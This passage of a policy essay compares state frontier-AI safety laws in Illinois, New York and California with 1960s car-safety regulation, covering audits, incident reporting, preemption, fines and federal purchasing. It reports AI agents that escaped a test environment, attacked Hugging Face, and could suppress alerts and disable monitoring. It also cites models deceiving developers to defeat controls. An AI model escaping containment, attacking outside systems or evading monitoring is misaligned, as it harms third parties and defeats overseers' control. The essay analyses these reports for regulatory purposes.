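The annual audit is the largest difference. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier-model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must also show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. This gives the auditor a stronger right of access than OpenAI's assessors got by agreement.

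However, the Illinois auditor checks whether the company complied with the law's section on frameworks, not whether its models are safe. A company with a weak framework could pass every year. The company also chooses the auditor, and state officials are entitled only to a redacted copy of the report.

Of Illinois, New York and California, only Illinois required independent audits in July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's amended RAISE Act does not require a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough, although Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported that the state does. California legislators have proposed SB 813, which would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405, which would have set up a state register of AI auditors.

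### Which incidents developers must report

California's reporting rule was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but it may not have covered the attack. All three laws recognize four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm
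- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If the Hugging Face attack injured nobody and cost less than that, only the fourth heading could have required OpenAI to report it. The company could argue that agents that escaped through a gap in a test environment had not deceived anyone. The agents that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring fit that heading better, but officials would still have to show that those agents raised the risk of catastrophe.

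Police in the 1950s recorded crashes that hurt only one person, but the AI laws could leave out a break-in at another company, the kind of smaller failure that might be an early sign of a larger one.

The public will also learn little from the reports that developers do file. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, and the states will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Readers could learn from these totals that incidents had doubled, but not whose models were responsible. Cornell's crash researchers similarly pooled all makes of car. State officials will know which developers reported incidents, though, and no official before 1966 had comparable information about cars.

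Employees are another source of information. California's SB 53 protects those who work on serious AI risks if they report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This protection doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, so it might not have protected the OpenAI employees who believed the company had fired them over their contact with evaluators. A broader California whistleblower law still applies.

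California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates to the employee, though Davis Wright Tremaine describes this as an Illinois addition. New York's AI law has no whistleblower provisions.

### One text in three states

Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three state laws are. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers them a de facto national standard, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls them part of an "emerging patchwork".

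The first description fits the frontier laws better. New York repealed its original version of the RAISE Act and replaced it with one that follows California's law. Under the early seat belt laws, a manufacturer could need a separate approval in each state, whereas an AI developer can publish one framework on one website, report every incident within 72 hours and hire one auditor who meets the Illinois rules. The developer will still have to file separate forms and pay separate fees, but it won't have to build anything differently for each state.

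These are all duties to disclose, and a disclosure made for one state is available to everyone. The effect of a state's design rule outside that state would be harder to predict. If a state required a filter on questions about dangerous viruses, a developer could turn it on only for users there, much as dealers added belts to cars they sold in Wisconsin. If the state required a different training method, the developer would have to train two models, change the model for everyone or leave the state. A large state would then have leverage over the model's design, as it might have had over steering columns, but none of the three laws requires a particular training method.

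The state laws are so similar partly because legislators borrowed from the industry. The California and New York laws both state that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice. Legislators also borrowed SAE's seat belt standard, but that standard specified how strong a belt had to be. Each AI developer decides what is enough in its own framework, so the states have borrowed a type of document without any required level of safety.

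The three laws therefore give little support to the idea that split authority will stop states from acting. Split authority could still discourage research, because everyone else benefits when one state pays for better tests. But The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new center at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help New York review companies' frameworks. VESC's entire 1966 budget was probably well under $1 million in today's money.

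### Attempts to override the states

The federal government has tried several times to override state AI laws, so far without a statute.

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws | Still in effect as a directive, but it repealed no state law |
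| February 2026 | The White House wrote to Utah's Senate leader against a frontier AI bill | The bill died |
| March 2026 | The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress had passed none by December |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that federal law displaces conflicting state AI laws | Open to public comment through July |
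| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding certain duties for AI developers | Its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it |

Broadband Breakfast reported most of these events in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and in its profiles of other participants in the debate.

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has made this argument against every step the administration has taken, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But an order can make a law costly to keep, and this one threatened states that had "onerous" AI laws with the loss of some federal broadband money. In 1965 the House had wanted to use the same kind of threat for the opposite purpose, taking highway money from states without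 an approved safety program.

Pressure may already have led Colorado to weaken its law on discrimination by AI systems. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged the law in court, and in May 2026 the governor signed a weaker replacement before any judge had ruled. This timing does not prove that the lawsuits caused the change.

Utah is a clearer case. A bill there would have required safety plans and incident reports from the same class of developers that California's law covers, and it passed a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the Senate after the administration declared itself "categorically opposed". Illinois, which has a Democratic governor, passed its law anyway.

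The main bill in Congress has changed a great deal. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The three state laws deal almost entirely with those subjects.

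After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan proposed turning the ban into a floor, which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

### Should federal law displace state rules?

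In 1966 Congress also overrode the states, but only where it was setting federal standards. New York lost the power to set its own steering-column rule because a national rule was replacing it. The moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025 would have removed state AI rules without replacing them with federal safety standards.

Unlike the 1966 Act, Trahan's floor would let a state demand more than the federal standard. But someone would have to decide whether, for example, a state law that requires faster incident reports but no audit protects people more or less than the federal one.

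The main arguments for overriding state AI laws now are cost and consistency. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wants one set of rules for all 50 states. He told a panel in December that differing rules would burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He pointed out that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they can use to do it.

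That conflict is real, but it does not involve the frontier laws, whose main duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. Schruers's group also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption. The group's count of 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 includes laws of every kind. A company would save far less if Congress removed only three nearly identical disclosure laws than if it removed all 131.

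Leaving the matter to the states also raises a democratic objection, since voters elsewhere have no say if California's rule becomes the national one. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, accepts part of this argument. He thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposes a freeze on state laws before it does so. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against such a freeze.

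The history of seat belts supports Fiefia on timing. The state belt laws of 1961 to 1964 probably pushed car makers to fit belts nationwide two years before Congress passed a general law. If Congress had banned those state laws in 1961 while it considered a national standard, buyers would probably have waited longer for belts. The argument for displacing state AI laws will become stronger if states start to require different designs. For now, displacing them would remove the states' incident-reporting duties without a federal substitute and save developers little.

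### Fines, staff and powers

The maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The 1966 fine of $4 on a car for which a dealer paid $2,000 was the same share. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005 percent, or about 26 minutes of sales.

Suppose such a company expects a new model to raise its sales by 5 percent, and an honest incident report would delay the model by a month. The delay would cost the company about $83 million in sales. Hiding the incident would risk a fine of $1 million, or $3 million in New York or Illinois if the company had broken the law before. Fines for several violations could add up, but a company that failed to send New York four quarterly summaries might owe as much as $10 million, which is still less than the delay would cost.

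Car makers obeyed the first federal standards even though fines were small and almost nobody was checking, so a law with low fines can still work. But anyone could take a 1968 car apart and see whether it had a collapsible steering column, while people outside an AI company may not know that it failed to report an incident. The size of the fine therefore matters more for incident reporting than it did for steering columns.

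Smaller developers face even less risk of being fined. California and New York require any company that trains a frontier model to report critical incidents, but the laws' main fines apply only to large developers.

Enforcement also depends on what officials can do before something goes wrong. The 1966 Act let federal officials enter factories and test cars, but SB 53 gives California's emergency office no power to enter a laboratory or test a model. The office receives and reviews reports, and the attorney general can investigate only if there is some reason to suspect a violation.

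New York has prepared more thoroughly. Its law created an office in the Department of Financial Services, which the department calls the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. The office can write further rules and charges large developers for its costs. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement unit on November 17. Large developers must register by January 1, and the state can fine those that don't $1,000 a day. The fine is trivial for companies of this size, but registration gives officials a named contact at each one.

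New York and Illinois cannot penalize anyone under these laws until 2027. California has been able to since January 2026, but the claims Attorney General Rob Bonta announced against OpenAI in November rest on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Those laws cover harm that falls short of SB 53's definition of an incident. They also let him ask a judge to order changes in how the company tests its models, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. SB 53 allows such claims because it adds to a developer's other legal duties without replacing them.

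Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois law in the House, compared it to the safeguards governments built for cars, electricity and air travel. Among car laws, it more closely resembles the state laws of the early 1960s than the 1966 Act. The state AI laws impose a duty and a penalty, but no official has set a level of safety that a model must reach.

### The government as a buyer

Federal purchasing could fill that gap if the government refused to buy models that failed a safety test. As with cars, the effect on other customers would depend largely on how much a separate government version cost to make.

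A developer can often make a separate version of its AI software cheaply, for example by switching on an extra filter or keeping longer records for one customer without changing the service for everyone else. Contract terms that require only such changes would protect federal agencies but do little for the public. If the government required safer training, the developer would probably either change the model for everyone or give up the contract, because training a second frontier model just for the government would be very expensive.

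AI developers could realistically refuse government contracts because the contracts are small relative to their revenue. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. For a developer with $20 billion in annual sales, the full $200 million spent in one year would be 1 percent of revenue. That is a larger share than GSA's order for 3,177 sedans was of the car market, but still too small to pay for much redesign.

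Other agencies have even less money at stake. In August 2025 GSA announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would offer their chat products to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. In the 1960s, car makers sometimes declined to bid because government orders brought so little profit. The AI companies accepted almost no money, presumably because they hoped agencies would become regular customers, and that hope gives the government some influence.

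The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs federal agencies' spending and management, has used that influence mostly for other aims. In memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, it told agencies to test AI before using it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety, and to keep humans in charge. This helps protect people from bad decisions about their benefits, for example, but the duty falls on the agency that uses the AI. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covered purchasing, including competition among sellers and control of government data.

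In December 2025 another memorandum, M-26-04, required agencies to write into their contracts that language models must be truthful and ideologically neutral. The government was therefore willing to set requirements for the product's design, which GSA had seldom done for cars before 1964. But the memorandum did not require proof that a model would not escape its developer's control or help someone make a weapon.

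A government buyer can also ask for fewer safeguards, and state laws leave room for this. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and all three states' definitions of catastrophic risk exclude risks from lawful federal activity. If a federal contract required a developer to keep an incident secret, for example, the developer could argue that California's reporting rule did not apply. Under the Roberts law, by contrast, government contracts could add to the safety equipment that other laws required but not reduce it.

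The FRONTIER Act would leave states' own purchasing rules in place even if it blocked new state duties for developers, just as the 1966 Act let states set stricter standards for their own cars. A state that could no longer require audits by law could still refuse to buy from an unaudited company, but this would cost the company little unless other large buyers did the same.
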